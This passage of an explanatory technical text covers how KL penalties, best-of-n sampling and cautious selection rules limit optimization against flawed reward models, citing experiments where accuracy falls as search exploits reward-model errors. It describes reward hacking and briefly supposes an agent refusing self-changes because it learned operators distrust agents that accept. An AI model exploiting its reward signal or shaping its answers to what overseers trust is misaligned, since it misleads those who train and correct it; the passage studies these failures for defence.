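| Cost only | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.56 |
| Both equally | 0.16 | 0.26 | −0.53 |
| Distrust only | 0.16 | 0.02 | −2.62 |

The first agent should accept both offers and the third should decline both. The agent with both reasons should accept β = 2 and decline β = 5. It would rather have any β from 1 to about 3 than keep its current one, so a series of offers would roughly measure its distrust.

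The offer has to be a higher β rather than more computers. A distrustful agent could use more computers to check its proxy, so accepting them would reveal little. One refusal is also weak evidence, since a soft agent often turns down things that would benefit it. The observer would have to repeat the offer and compare how often the agent refuses it with how often it refuses a change that makes no difference. Even then, an agent might refuse consistently because its base policy makes any change to itself very unlikely, or because it has learned that operators distrust agents that accept.

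### What makes a language model soft

Designers choose much of the softness of present language models during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is the reward minus a coefficient times the KL divergence from a reference model. This is the free-energy formula, with the reward model as U and the reference model as the base policy. The book's coefficient β corresponds to λ here.

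Its reason for the penalty is that a model trained on reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and that the reference model also supplies fluent language. The penalty expresses the designers' distrust of the reward model. They pick the coefficient, which can be any non-negative number in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), and the training program applies it. Once training ends, nothing penalizes the model for departing from the reference model. The model also need not represent the coefficient, so it may have no λ to use if someone offers it a higher β.

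The coefficient is only a rough guide to the finished model's β. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, developers of large models approximate the exact solution. They sample responses, score them and adjust the model a little at a time, so a model whose training stops early will usually be softer than the formula predicts.

Some developers leave the penalty out. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) compares training with and without it for Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on five sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose from 41.5% before training to 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it. But a program can check mathematics answers much more reliably than a reward model can judge an essay, so the penalty may still be needed when the scorer is flawed.

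*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty, partly to stop the model from overfitting to spurious rewards, but finds that the penalty increasingly dominates long training runs and slows learning. Its remedy is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, which changes the base policy. If each round of training reached the exact solution, it would multiply the odds by e^(βU) again, so n rounds at β would have the same effect as one round at nβ. In the three-plan example, five rounds at β = 1 would give an average true value of −2.5, although the designers never lowered the penalty. Real rounds stop well short of the exact solution, but they move the policy in the same direction.

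### Choosing the best of many answers

Operators can also add optimization after training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses, a reward model scores them, and a program returns the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this needs no further training, but that a larger n can make it easier to find responses that exploit the reward model's errors.

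Best-of-n selection happens outside the language model, which writes each response as it did before, but the system as a whole optimizes harder. If no two responses have the same score, the KL divergence of the system's output from the model's own distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 5.2 nats when n = 512. In practice, n stays low largely because generating more responses is expensive, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of n as a trade-off between expected reward and that cost. Plain best-of-n is therefore soft because of a cost that its operators pay.

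The three-plan example shows what to expect as sampling gets cheaper. If a program picks the best of n plans drawn from the base policy, the average true value rises to 0.78 at n = 27, then falls, and is negative from n = 183 onwards.

Experiments with language models have found the same rise and fall. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with demonstrating it for best-of-n in 2023. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, write up to 512 responses per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A reward model then picked one response to each problem. The accuracy of the chosen answers peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 responses.

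They then added a penalty for unfamiliar responses. A second, smaller network learned to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When it predicted poorly, the response was probably unlike those it was trained on, so the program subtracted points in proportion to the error. The reward model had ranked one long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

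| Accuracy at its peak → at n = 512 | Reward model alone | Reward model and penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline everywhere but didn't remove it. The second network had trained only on GSM8K problems, and on the two harder sets the best results came from ignoring the reward model. So how much weight to give the reward model depends on the task, and a setting that worked on GSM8K would have given it too much weight on BigBench-Hard.

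### Separating caution from computation

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, trace the problem to best-of-n having only one setting, n. A larger n makes the candidates more likely to include a good response, but it also weakens the only safeguard against errors in the reward model. Their bound on how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy has two main terms. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, and the other is √n times the reward model's root-mean-square error, so taking 100 times as many samples makes the second term ten times as large.

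Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate setting for caution. It follows the cutoff rule of a worst-case agent that knows a bound on its proxy's root-mean-square error. More samples let the program follow this rule more accurately without making the rule less cautious. Huang and colleagues prove that, for a given level of caution, performance never falls below a fixed floor, however many samples the program draws.

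The rule also takes less computation than the free-energy formula. The number of samples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the range of scores divided by the caution setting. Sampling from the free-energy solution by accepting and rejecting responses can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with that ratio. If the ratio is 10, the rule needs tens of samples, while the free-energy solution can need more than 20,000.

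Huang and colleagues generated 20,000 responses per prompt and compared the two methods with a budget of 8,192 responses. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to a single response, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised it by 12% to 13%. The cautious method did better in 8 of 12 combinations of task and reward model, but the error ranges overlapped in all of them except the first one described here. The comparison also favored the cautious method, because the researchers picked its best caution setting but kept n at its maximum for best-of-n.

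These experiments in effect apply the price test to two selection programs. As n grew, best-of-n kept raising the reward model's score while accuracy fell. The cautious method's score stopped rising at a level that depended on its caution setting. But the results show only how the two programs behave when someone else supplies the samples. Neither program could obtain more samples, and the experiments didn't offer the language model a choice.

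Sriraman and Block (2026) defend plain best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge a method by how often its response beats one from the original model. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, and the cautious rule of Huang and colleagues can be much worse. Too large an n still does harm, so they propose a variant that penalizes a policy only where it makes a response more than M times as likely as the original model does. A quantilizer with q = 1/M would incur no penalty. They prove that the variant's performance doesn't decay as n grows.

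### Finding the point where more search does harm

All these methods need somebody to choose a setting, which requires some idea of where the harm begins. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate that point in advance for general-purpose AI, so developers should limit optimization on principle. Some measurements of true value make it possible to do better in narrow cases.

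*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that under best-of-n the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. The paper also studies a softer version, in which the program picks among the n responses with probabilities proportional to e^(βU). In this version, the turning point comes where the covariance between the proxy and the true reward is zero, the same condition that gives β = 1.9 in the three-plan example. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, finds this point using a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores.

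In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of proxy scores. From about n = 50, the softer version with the best β got about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each and trained small reward models on the judgments of a larger one. Tuning β again avoided the decline in true reward. But they used the larger model's judgments as the true reward, so the test couldn't show what happens when the calibration data contain the same errors as the proxy.

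A method from October 2026 needs no true scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow normal distributions, and correct responses score higher on average but wrong ones vary more. Small samples then favor correct responses, while very large ones favor wrong ones. The balance tips at roughly

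n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore put the stopping point off by a factor of hundreds.

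Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong ones often varied more. Their program fits two normal curves to the scores as they arrive, assumes that the curve with the higher mean represents correct responses, and stops sampling once it estimates that n has passed n*. With the reward model that was easiest to exploit, this improved accuracy and saved computation on the problems where extra samples did harm. It did not improve accuracy on the others. They report that the assumption about the two curves is rarely wrong in practice, and they add a conservative guard in case it is. They leave cases where wrong answers score higher on average to further research.
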